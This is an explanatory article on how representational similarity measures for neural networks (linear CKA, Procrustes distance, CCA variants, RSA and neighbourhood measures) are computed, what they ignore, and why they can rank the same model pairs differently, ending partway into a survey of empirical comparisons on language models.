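# Why measures of neural network similarity rank the same models differently

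## What the similarity measures compute

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. To find out whether two networks process inputs in the same way, researchers often run both on the same inputs and apply a formula, called a similarity measure, that returns a single score for how alike the two sets of activations are. They have used these scores to study whether networks trained from different random starting weights end up alike, which layers of two architectures correspond, and whether networks become more alike as they get larger. Researchers have not settled on one measure, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) lists more than thirty.

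The choice of similarity measure can reverse a conclusion. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compares copies of BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons each, that differ only in the random seed used in training. It measures the distance from each layer of one network to every other layer of that network and to every layer of a second network, averaged over five such pairs. Under PWCCA, which correlates weighted sums of neurons, layer 7 of the first network is further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of its own network. Under linear CKA, which compares how each network relates the inputs to one another, layer 7 of the first network is closer to layer 7 of the second than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. For the same networks and sentences, changing the seed therefore makes more difference to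 layer 7 than moving three layers away under PWCCA, but less under linear CKA.

### Representations as matrices

Suppose a researcher feeds $n$ inputs to a network and records the activations of a layer with $p_1$ neurons. The layer's representation is the matrix $X$ of these activations, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. Recording a layer with $p_2$ neurons in a second network on the same inputs gives a matrix $Y$ with $n$ rows and $p_2$ columns.

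Some networks require a further choice before their activations fit this form. A language model produces activations for each token (a word or a piece of one), and different models split the same text into different tokens. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with about 7 billion parameters, using only the activations for the final token of each prompt. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with vision models, averaging the language models' activations over all the tokens of a caption.

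The rows of $X$ and $Y$ correspond because row 5, for example, is the same input in both, but the columns, which represent neurons, don't correspond. A network's neurons have no natural order, because shuffling the neurons of a hidden layer and shuffling the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. Neuron 12 in one network therefore has no particular relationship to neuron 12 in another.

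Shuffling the neurons in one layer may not make them match those in another one by one, because the layers may have different widths and a feature held by one neuron in the first network may be spread across many in the second. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 attempt by Wang and colleagues to allow for this spreading. They searched two networks for groups of neurons such that each neuron in either group was, within some tolerance, a weighted sum of neurons in the other. In the intermediate layers, even the largest such groups were very small. Most measures now in use align the two spaces as wholes or compare relations between inputs, instead of matching individual neurons.

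### Centring and scaling

Researchers usually centre and scale the activation matrices before comparing them. Centring subtracts each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs. Scaling divides the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that networks do not count as different only because one has larger activations overall. Ding and colleagues apply both before every comparison, but Huh and colleagues scale each input's row to unit length, and they truncate values above the 95th percentile because transformers tend to produce a few extreme activations. In the formulas that follow, $X$ and $Y$ are already centred.

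### The formulas

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, starts from the table $XX^\top$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of inputs $i$ and $j$, which is large when the network gives them similar activations. CKA is the normalised overlap of two such tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

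The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one network also have a large one in the other. The right-hand form gives the same number by comparing neurons instead of inputs. It takes the inner product of every neuron in $X$ with every neuron in $Y$ and sums the squares. Other versions of CKA replace the inner product of two inputs with a different function, such as the RBF kernel, which decreases as the inputs get farther apart. Kornblith and colleagues found that the RBF kernel and the inner product gave similar results in most of their experiments.

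Procrustes distance comes from a classical alignment problem. It asks which rotation or reflection $Q$ brings $X$ closest to $Y$, and reports the distance that remains:

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F=\left(\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A distance of zero means one representation is a rotated or reflected copy of the other. The right-hand form also works when the two layers differ in width. If both matrices have Frobenius norm 1, the squared distance lies between 0 and 2. Ding and colleagues report the squared distance, which changes the values but not how pairs of representations rank.

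Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ whose values over the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is $\rho_1$. The search then repeats, with each new weighted sum uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network, until it has used up the narrower layer. With $p_1$ as the smaller width, mean CCA is the plain average:

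$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i),\qquad \text{mean CCA}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i$$

It is high when the neurons of one network, suitably mixed, reproduce those of the other. Every direction counts equally in this average, however little the activations vary along it, and two variants try to correct for that. SVCCA first reduces each representation to its largest principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), usually enough of them to retain 99% of the variance. Writing $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ for the reduced matrices,

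$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\text{mean CCA}(\tilde X,\tilde Y)$$

This is the average correlation between the parts of the two representations that carry nearly all the variance. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) retains every direction but gives each correlation a weight:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle Xw_i,\,x_j\rangle|$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. A correlation counts for more when its weighted sum $Xw_i$ resembles the neurons that the network actually has. The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score. There is also more than one PWCCA in circulation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set $\alpha_i$ to the sum of the absolute values of $Xw_i$ over the inputs, with no reference to the individual neurons. Two papers that both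 report PWCCA may not have computed the same quantity.

RSA (representational similarity analysis) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings. For each network it builds a table $D$ of distances between every two inputs, then correlates the two tables:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S\big(\mathrm{vec}(D_X),\,\mathrm{vec}(D_Y)\big)$$

The operation $\mathrm{vec}$ lists each distance once, giving 499,500 numbers for 1,000 inputs, and $\rho_S$ is Spearman's rank correlation. RSA is high when ranking the pairs of inputs from closest to furthest gives the same order in both networks. The formula does not specify which distance to use. The original version uses one minus the Pearson correlation between two rows, and other versions use Euclidean distance.

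Neighbourhood measures discard almost all of that table. For each input $i$ they take the set $N_X(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours in $X$ and the set $N_Y(i)$ in $Y$, and count the overlap:

$$\text{mutual }k\text{-NN}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k},\qquad \text{Jaccard}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{|N_X(i)\cup N_Y(i)|}$$

Mutual k-NN is the share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over inputs. Jaccard similarity divides the same overlap by the number of distinct neighbours across both sets, so each neighbour that appears in only one set lowers the score further. Huh and colleagues define mutual k-NN as the overlap divided by $k$, but a summary table in their paper describes it as intersection over union, which is the Jaccard formula. They look only at neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated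 things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

### What each measure ignores

For each measure, certain changes to a representation leave the score unchanged. These changes are called the measure's invariances. A translation adds a constant to each neuron's activations, and the constant can differ between neurons. An invertible linear map replaces $X$ with $XA$ for any invertible matrix $A$, so it can stretch some directions and shrink others.

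| Measure | Permutation of neurons | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Translation | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | if scaled first | if centred first | no |
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | only if the retained subspace stays the same |
| PWCCA | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
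| RSA, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA, correlation distance | yes | no | yes | if centred first | no |
| Mutual k-NN and Jaccard, cosine similarity | yes | yes | yes | if centred first | no |

Most entries follow the tables in Klabunde and colleagues' survey and in Kornblith and colleagues' paper, but two depart from the survey. The survey marks PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the neurons, but the weights are sums over all the neurons, so order doesn't affect them. It also marks RSA with correlation distance as unchanged by translation, but the Pearson correlation between two rows removes only a shift that is the same for every neuron. Other translations leave the score unchanged only if the activations are centred first. The two transformations listed as changing the PWCCA score do so only when applied to the network that supplies the weights. An invertible map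 of the other network's activations doesn't change the score.

The case for permutation invariance is the strongest, since the order of neurons is arbitrary. Rotation invariance needs more justification. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a rotation preserves every distance and inner product between inputs. They also argue that when the starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians, training with rotated activations yields the same distribution of training runs as training with the original ones. The case for rotation invariance fails where single axes carry meaning. The survey gives the example of interpretable word embeddings in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". A rotation would destroy the meaning of that axis, which a researcher may care about.

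Uniform scaling and translation are less contentious because later weights and biases can usually absorb them. However, in their work on language models, Klabunde and colleagues note that a translation can change the output when the final classification layer has no bias term, and they ran their comparison both with and without translation invariance.

Researchers disagree most about whether a measure should ignore invertible linear maps. If the next layer computes $\sigma(XW+\beta)$, replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible $A$, so it seems natural to treat $X$ and $XA$ as the same representation. Raghu and colleagues argued this way when they proposed SVCCA in 2017. Kornblith and colleagues reply that $A$ affects training. Gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance, and networks trained from different seeds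 develop similar large principal components, so they think a measure should take the variance along each direction into account. Any invertible linear map can be broken down into a rotation or reflection, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation or reflection. A measure that ignores both rotation and the rescaling of individual neurons therefore ignores every invertible linear map. Two correctly computed measures can rank the same networks differently because they ignore different maps and give different weights to high-variance and low-variance directions.

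### Size, ranking and trend

Disagreement between measures can mean a difference in the size of the score, in the ranking of pairs, or in a trend across models.

A difference in size between scores from two measures usually means nothing. Suppose two networks share 5 of 10 nearest neighbours on every input. Mutual k-NN divides the 5 shared neighbours by 10 and gives 0.5, while Jaccard similarity divides them by the 15 distinct neighbours in the two sets and gives 0.33. Gröger and colleagues also treat raw CKA and mutual k-NN scores as not comparable. Measures without a clear upper bound are even harder to interpret, as Klabunde and colleagues found with the language models. When every pair gets roughly the same Procrustes score, it is unclear whether the models are all similar or all dissimilar.

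A difference in ranking is more serious, because rescaling the scores cannot remove it. In the BERT case, PWCCA and CKA put the same two comparisons in opposite order. Measures with the same invariances can also disagree in this way. Klabunde and colleagues applied four such measures, and the language model Falcon stood out as dissimilar under only two of them.

A trend is how similarity scores change with a property of the models, such as size or capability. Gröger and colleagues compute a separate trend for each measure by correlating its scores for 204 pairs, each made up of a vision model and a language model, with the language model's performance. Claims that networks converge are based on such trends.

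### Computing agreement

To find out how far two measures agree on a ranking, a researcher collects a pool of models, scores every pair in the pool under each measure, reverses the sign of any distance so that higher means more alike, and correlates the two lists. Pearson correlation would reward measures whose scores happen to lie on a straight line against each other, so the usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each score with its rank and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. For $m$ pairs without ties,

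$$\rho_S=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. Kendall's $\tau$ instead goes through every two entries in the list and asks whether both measures put them in the same order. It is the number of matching orders minus the number of reversed ones, divided by the total.

Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$ both run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, but they can give different values for the same two rankings. Suppose one measure ranks the six pairs formed by four models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4. The squared differences sum to 10, so $\rho$ is $1-60/210$, or 0.71. Of the 15 possible comparisons between two pairs, 4 are reversed, so $\tau$ is $(11-4)/15$, or 0.47. A Spearman figure from one paper is therefore not directly comparable with a Kendall figure from another.

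High agreement between two measures is weak evidence that a trend found with one would appear with the other. If the measures correlate with each other at 0.8 over a set of model pairs, and one correlates with model size at 0.5, the other's correlation with size can be as low as −0.12. Two measures can also both show a strong trend while ordering the individual pairs quite differently. If they correlate with model size at $a$ and $b$ over the same pairs, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from $ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$ to $ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$. With $a=b=0.8$, the lower limit is 0.28.

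The p-values reported for these correlations can overstate the evidence. Huh and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between measures over 78 vision models and report that every p-value is below $2.24\times10^{-105}$. Seventy-eight models make 3,003 pairs, and the ordinary test treats each pair as independent evidence. But each model is in 77 pairs, so one odd network, such as the single randomly initialised one in that pool, can shift 77 scores at once, probably in the same direction under every measure. Also, 49 of the 78 models are ResNet-18 networks trained with the same kind of objective, and pairs among them make up 1,176 of the 3,003, or 39%. The amount of independent evidence is therefore much closer to 78 than to 3,003.

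Even if the 3,003 pairs were independent, a rank correlation of about 0.4 would produce a p-value that small. The p-value therefore rules out zero agreement, which nobody expected, but doesn't show whether the agreement is moderate or nearly perfect. A fairer test would relabel the 78 networks at random under one measure, recompute the correlation, and repeat this many times to see how often chance produces a correlation at least as high. To judge how stable the correlation is, one can leave out one model or one model family at a time and see how much it changes.

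## Why different formulas can order the same networks differently

A rank correlation shows how much two measures disagree, but not why. One cause is that the formulas for linear CKA, Procrustes distance and CCA each treat the variance of a representation differently, which is enough to reverse a ranking even with perfect data and correct code.

### How variance enters each score

The singular value decomposition writes any centred representation as a sum of principal components:

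$$X=\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\;u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $u_i$ is a pattern over the inputs, with one number per input, and $v_i$ is the direction among the neurons that carries this pattern. Both have length 1. If $X$ has Frobenius norm 1, the $\lambda_i$ sum to 1, and each $\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along component $i$.

Suppose a second network has the same patterns over the inputs but with different shares $\mu_i$. Its neuron directions can be completely different, since none of the three measures responds to a rotation. Substituting both sums into the formulas gives

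$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\mu_i^2}},\qquad \|X^\top Y\|_*=\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i\mu_i},\qquad \text{mean CCA}=1$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of variances. The nuclear norm in the middle is the Procrustes similarity. The squared Procrustes distance is 2 minus twice this similarity, so the distance and the similarity rank pairs of networks identically. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) showed that the Procrustes similarity is the same quantity that some papers call normalised Bures similarity. Mean CCA contains no variances, and equals 1 as long as both networks have some variance along every shared pattern.

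A component that holds 60% of the variance in both networks adds 0.36 to the numerator of CKA, and one that holds 1% adds 0.0001. The same components add 0.6 and 0.01 to Procrustes similarity. The larger component therefore counts 60 times as much as the smaller one under Procrustes similarity and 3,600 times as much under CKA.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the same contrast by damaging a representation. They replaced component $k$ with random noise of equal variance and compared the result with the original:

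$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{Procrustes similarity}\approx 1-\lambda_k$$

They then did this to recordings from five experiments on monkeys, one component at a time, and the scores closely matched the two formulas. They also report Procrustes similarity as an angle, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This leaves the ranking unchanged but spreads out the scores near 1. Losing a component with 1% of the variance lowers Procrustes similarity by 0.01 and the angular score by 0.09.

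### One reference and three alternatives

Take a reference representation A with 41 components. The first has a variance share of 0.6, and the other forty have 0.01 each. Three other representations of the same inputs depart from it in different ways:

- B keeps only A's first component, which then holds all the variance.
- C keeps all 41 patterns but changes their shares to 0.3 for the first and 0.0175 for each of the others.
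- D keeps the first component as it is and replaces the other forty with patterns uncorrelated with any of A's, again at 0.01 each.

| Compared with A | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean CCA over 41 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.994 | 0.775 | 0.024 |
| C | 0.969 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.989 | 0.600 | 0.024 |

For B, only the first component contributes. CKA is 0.6 divided by the length of A's list of variances, $\sqrt{0.36+40\times0.0001}=0.603$, and Procrustes similarity is $\sqrt{0.6\times1}$. For D, CKA is $0.36/0.364$, because the forty replaced components contributed only 0.004 of the 0.364. They contributed 0.4 of the Procrustes similarity, which therefore falls from 1 to 0.6.

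CKA ranks the three B, D, C, while Procrustes similarity ranks them C, B, D. The differences in rank are 1, 1 and 2, so Spearman's correlation is $1-36/24=-0.5$. With three pairs and no ties, the correlation can take only four values, so this example shows that the definitions allow a reversal, but it doesn't show how often real networks produce one. The CKA scores span only 0.025, so noise could easily swap B and D in a real study.

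Both orders are calculated correctly. Weighted sums of C's neurons reproduce every neuron of A exactly, whereas the best weighted sums of B's or D's neurons recover only 60% of A's variance. A researcher interested in whether a network preserves A's information would therefore put C first. But the component that dominates the distances between inputs in A has only half as large a share in C, so a researcher interested in those distances has a reason to put C last.

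B's mean CCA score depends on how missing correlations are counted. B has one component, so one canonical correlation is 1 and the other forty are missing. Counting the missing ones as zero gives $1/41$. Gröger and colleagues list only as many correlations as the rank of the whitened cross-covariance, and averaging over just those would give B, C and D a score of 1. SVCCA with the usual 99% threshold reduces B to one dimension and averages over the dimensions of the narrower representation, so B and C both score 1 and D scores about 0.025. B therefore ties for last place under mean CCA when missing correlations count as zero, and for first place under SVCCA.

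Cloos and colleagues also tested for this effect by adjusting random noise step by step to raise its similarity to a reference dataset, recording which components of the reference the noise picked up along the way. When the reference had two components of equal variance, the noise picked up both at similar scores, whether similarity was measured with CKA or angular Procrustes. As the second component's variance shrank, the noise still picked it up well before the score neared 1 with angular Procrustes, but only at high scores with CKA. The pattern was the same when the reference was monkey brain recordings or Gaussian noise with the same variances as those recordings, which suggests that it comes from the variances rather than something peculiar to brain activity.

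In one dataset, from the frontal eye field, a decoder was less accurate at telling whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion when it used noise optimised to a CKA near 1 than when it used the original recordings. Cloos and colleagues caution that the results of such experiments depend on the optimiser as well as the measure. But the same weakness follows from the formulas, and Ding and colleagues saw it when they deleted components from BERT.

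### What the weights mean for a decoder

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) give these weights a practical meaning. They consider a later neuron that has to produce a target value for each input from a weighted sum of a layer's neurons. For each of two networks, they find the best weighted sum, subject to a penalty, and take the inner product of the two sets of outputs. They then average this inner product over random targets whose values are uncorrelated between inputs and have equal variance.

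This average equals linear CKA, once normalised, if the penalty is on the size of the weights, and it equals the mean squared canonical correlation if the penalty is on the size of the output. The two differ because a component with little variance needs large weights to read out. A penalty on weights therefore makes the decoder reproduce each component of the target in proportion to $\lambda_i$, while a penalty on output makes it reproduce every available component at the same strength. Ridge regression combines the penalties and scales component $i$ by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+c)$, where a larger constant $c$ suppresses small components more strongly.

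CKA is therefore a sensible choice if whatever reads the layer can use only strong signals, and CCA is a sensible choice if it can amplify weak ones without penalty. Real networks presumably fall between these two cases.

Measures that use the same decoder can still rank networks differently. Harvey and colleagues also consider the average squared distance between the two outputs. With total variance 1 and a matching penalty on weights, that distance is $\sum_i(\lambda_i-\mu_i)^2$ for representations with the same patterns. It is 0.008 for D, 0.092 for C and 0.164 for B, so the order is D, C, B. CKA put B first because it divides by the Euclidean norms of the two lists of variances, which cancels the increase in the first component's variance from 0.6 to 1 in B.

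### Nearby inputs and distant inputs

Neighbourhood measures depend on the patterns as well as the lists of variances. In A, the forty small components supply 40% of the average squared distance between two inputs. Among inputs that nearly coincide along the first component, they supply almost all of the squared distance, so they largely determine which inputs are nearest neighbours. B lacks these components, so although its CKA with A is 0.994, an input's nearest neighbours in B would usually not be its nearest neighbours in A.

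Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, illustrate the split between local and global agreement with a simulation of 20 points in 5 classes. Mutual k-NN and RSA scores are not on a common scale, so they built a version of RSA that can move from local to global. It ranks all the distances between inputs once in each network, giving ranks $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$, and then computes a weighted correlation of the ranks:

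$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u)(v_{ij}-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}(v_{ij}-\bar v)^2}}$$

The means $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ use the same weights. In the local version, $W_{ij}$ is 1 if either input is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in either network, and 0 otherwise. When $k$ equals the number of other inputs, every weight is 1 and the formula becomes ordinary RSA.

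In one simulation, the two representations had the same arrangement of points within each class, but the classes were in different positions. The local score was 1.00 for $k$ up to 3, while global RSA was 0.14. In the other, the classes kept their positions but the points within each class swapped places. The local score at $k=1$ was −0.16, while global RSA was 0.93. The real language models that Wu and Khosla studied resemble the second case, in that they agree more globally than locally.

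Global RSA barely responds to the swaps because most pairs join points in different classes. If each class has 4 points, only 30 of the 190 pairs join points in the same class, and a change confined to those 30 has little effect on a correlation over all 190.

A neighbourhood measure can miss the swaps too. If the classes are far apart, every point's three nearest neighbours are the other members of its class, however the points move within it, so mutual k-NN with $k=3$ is 1 in both cases. With $k=1$, it is still 1 for the rearranged classes but drops for the swapped points. Two researchers could both report "local" agreement and reach different conclusions because they chose different values of $k$.

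CKA can also emphasise local structure, as neighbourhood measures do. Gröger and colleagues note that this happens when CKA uses a narrow RBF kernel. All pairs beyond a certain distance then count as equally dissimilar, so only differences among close pairs affect the score.

### Where RSA and CKA coincide

Some measures with different names and histories produce the same number. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, states the exact condition. Let $K$ be the table of inner products between inputs and $D$ the table of squared Euclidean distances. Then

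$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$$

Centring a table subtracts its row and column means. This removes the terms $K_{ii}$ and $K_{jj}$, since $K_{ii}$ is constant along each row and $K_{jj}$ along each column. The centred distance table is therefore −2 times the centred inner-product table. If RSA compares two such tables by their cosine, the factors of −2 cancel and the score equals linear CKA.

Most RSA in use skips the centring or replaces the cosine with a correlation, and these choices can change the score greatly. Suppose one neuron gives activations −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs, and a neuron in another network gives 1, −2 and 1. The squared distances between pairs of activations are 1, 4 and 1 for the first neuron and 9, 0 and 9 for the second. Linear CKA is 0, uncentred cosine RSA is $1/3$, and Spearman RSA is −1. According to Williams, $1/3$ is the lowest value uncentred cosine RSA can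 take for three points in a plane, so a reader could mistake the minimum for weak similarity. His result does not extend to the Spearman version, which he describes as difficult to analyse mathematically.

The gap can be much smaller on larger data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) scored regions of the human brain for agreement between people viewing the same scenes. Across regions, Pearson RSA scores correlated at 0.99 with Spearman RSA scores and at 0.91 with CKA scores. Compared with RSA, CKA gave higher scores to one higher visual area and lower scores to early visual cortex, which the paper attributes to CKA's emphasis on dominant components. These results are for brain regions, and the gap could be wider among networks with more varied spectra.

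### What one score guarantees about another

If linear CKA is exactly 1, the Procrustes error is zero. A CKA of 1 means that the two tables of inner products are proportional, and centred sets of points with proportional inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection and an overall scale.

Just below 1, the guarantee can become very loose. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, bound the error that remains when one rotates and rescales a network to match a target:

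$$\text{error}\le(2r)^{1/4}\,\|K\|_F^{1/2}\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})^{1/4}$$

Here $K$ is the target's centred table of inner products, divided by the number of inputs. The number $r$ is the rank of the difference between that table and the other network's table, after rescaling the latter to the same Frobenius norm. It cannot exceed the sum of the two layers' widths. The bound assumes that the target layer is at least as wide as the other one, and it applies only to linear CKA. With A as the target and its total variance set to 1, the bound holds in all three cases:

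| Network matched to A | CKA | $r$ | Actual error | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.994 | 41 | 0.632 | 0.637 |
| C | 0.969 | 41 | 0.517 | 0.978 |
| D | 0.989 | 80 | 0.894 | 0.894 |

D reaches the limit, with a squared error equal to 80% of A's total variance even though its CKA with A is 0.989. For the same $r$ and $\|K\|_F$ as D, the bound guarantees a squared error below 10% only if CKA exceeds 0.9998. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the error shrinks faster, as the square root of $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, if the ranks stay fixed and the nonzero variances stay above some minimum. The faster rate may be of little use for real layers, which often have a long tail of tiny variances.

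Harvey and colleagues reach a related conclusion about their decoding distance by proving that the squared Procrustes distance is at most $\sqrt{R\,E}$, where $E$ is the average squared distance between the decoders' outputs and $R$ is roughly the number of directions over which the two tables of inner products differ. A small Procrustes distance always guarantees a small decoding distance, but the converse is guaranteed only if $R$ is small too. For D, $E$ is just 0.008, but the differences spread over 80 directions, so the bound is 0.8, and the squared Procrustes distance equals it.

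Procrustes distance is not stricter than CKA on every dataset. It was stricter when Cloos and colleagues optimised both scores together against the frontal eye field recordings: a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but not the other way round. The opposite happens when a reference has 1,000 components of equal variance and, in a copy, one component has grown to 5% of the total variance while the rest have shrunk slightly. Procrustes similarity is then 0.98, but CKA is only 0.54, because the square of the enlarged component's variance is greater than the squares of all the others combined. This case could plausibly occur in transformers, which have a few extreme activations.

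Linear predictivity guarantees even less about CKA. It is the share of one network's variance that weighted sums of the other network's neurons can reproduce. Yamins and Nayebi construct two layers from the same two uncorrelated features. One layer has $M$ copies of the first feature and a single copy of the second, and the other has the numbers reversed. Splitting the outgoing weights among the copies makes both layers pass identical values to the next layer. Each layer predicts the other perfectly, but

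$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

With 10 copies, CKA is 0.20, and it tends to zero as $M$ grows. Procrustes similarity falls more slowly, to 0.57 with 10 copies. A low CKA therefore cannot show that two layers carry different information. A CKA near the top of the scale does imply that a linear map can predict one layer well from the other. Regression can choose any linear map, including a rotation with rescaling, so the bound on the Procrustes error also limits how much variance regression leaves unexplained. When B predicts A, the limit is 41%, and regression leaves 40% unexplained.

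### Matching the preprocessing

Since CKA and CCA differ in how they use variance, a researcher can remove the variance differences and see whether the disagreement goes away. Whitening rescales every principal component of a representation to the same variance. Kornblith and colleagues point out that applying any rotation-invariant measure to whitened data makes it invariant to every invertible linear map, so the same step works for Euclidean RSA and for neighbourhood measures. If both layers have $p$ dimensions and invertible covariance matrices, whitened CKA and whitened Procrustes similarity become two averages of the canonical correlations:

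$$\mathrm{CKA}(X_w,Y_w)=\frac1p\sum_i\rho_i^2,\qquad \text{Procrustes similarity}(X_w,Y_w)=\frac1p\sum_i\rho_i$$

Mean CCA is invariant to invertible linear transformations, and CKA is not. One can test whether this explains their disagreement by ranking the same pairs with both measures on the original data, then whitening every representation, recomputing CKA, and checking how much the agreement rises. If it rises to nearly 1, the invariance accounts for the disagreement, but if it barely changes, the cause is something else.

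For A, B, C and D, whitened CKA and whitened Procrustes similarity give identical scores of 1.000 for C, 0.156 for B and 0.024 for D. Their rankings correlated at −0.5 before whitening and at 1 afterwards, so the variances caused all of the disagreement in this example. B's score is $1/\sqrt{41}$, rather than the 0.024 that mean CCA gives, because B has only one component and its covariance matrix is not invertible.

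Whitening can also be partial. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) introduced a parameter $\alpha$ that Harvey and colleagues use to move continuously from a CCA-based score at $\alpha=0$ to linear CKA at $\alpha=1$. Component $i$ has weight $\lambda_i/((1-\alpha)\lambda_i+\alpha)$ in the comparison. At $\alpha=0.5$ the scores are 0.986 for B, 0.973 for D and 0.962 for C, the same order as linear CKA. At $\alpha=0.1$ they are 0.951 for C, 0.850 for B and 0.723 for D, the same order as Procrustes. Reporting where the order changes is more informative than choosing one end, because it shows how much a conclusion depends on the small components.

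Full whitening gives the smallest components, which are often mostly noise, the same weight as the largest. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that CCA becomes sensitive to small perturbations when a representation's largest and smallest singular values are far apart. The test also needs more inputs than neurons. If agreement falls after whitening, noise is one possible reason, and repeating the calculation on different halves of the inputs would help check for it.

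Yamins and Nayebi propose a different way of matching representations, which merges duplicate features and weights each distinct one equally. They prove that CKA then equals 1 whenever two networks are exactly linearly related at adjacent layers and several other conditions hold, including that the task uses every feature. They leave open whether real networks come close enough to these conditions.

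Two measures with the same invariances can still rank imperfect matches differently, so whitening does not explain every disagreement. After whitening, both CKA and Procrustes similarity are unchanged by any invertible linear map of either network's representations. Suppose one pair of networks then has canonical correlations of 1 and 0, and another pair has 0.6 and 0.6. CKA gives the pairs 0.50 and 0.36, while Procrustes similarity gives them 0.50 and 0.60, so the two measures rank the pairs in opposite orders. CKA favours a perfect match in a few directions, while Procrustes similarity favours a moderate match in many.

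Whitening also doesn't remove the difference between nearby and distant inputs, or the choice between a cosine and a rank correlation in RSA. Software packages can also implement the same measure differently. Cloos and colleagues have gathered about 100 similarity measures from 14 packages and count at least 12 versions of CKA alone. A researcher should therefore recompute both measures from the same activations, with the formulas written out, before attributing any remaining disagreement to the networks.

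## Studies that rank the same networks with several measures

Two similarity measures can rank the same pairs of networks in opposite orders even when both formulas are correct, but finding out how often this happens requires testing real networks. Researchers who have done this report average or pairwise rank correlations between measures from 0.35 to 0.97. The choice of measures explains only part of that range, because the same measures can agree well on one set of networks or inputs and poorly on another.

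### Four measures with the same invariances

In an early study from 2023, Klabunde and colleagues compared 11 language models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama, Falcon, GPT-J and StableLM Alpha. They recorded the last layer before the output on two sets of prompts. The Winogrande prompts are questions about which of two options fills a gap in a sentence, and the HumanEval prompts describe short programs for the model to write. They added two versions of CodeLlama for HumanEval, so there are 55 pairs of models on Winogrande and 78 on HumanEval.

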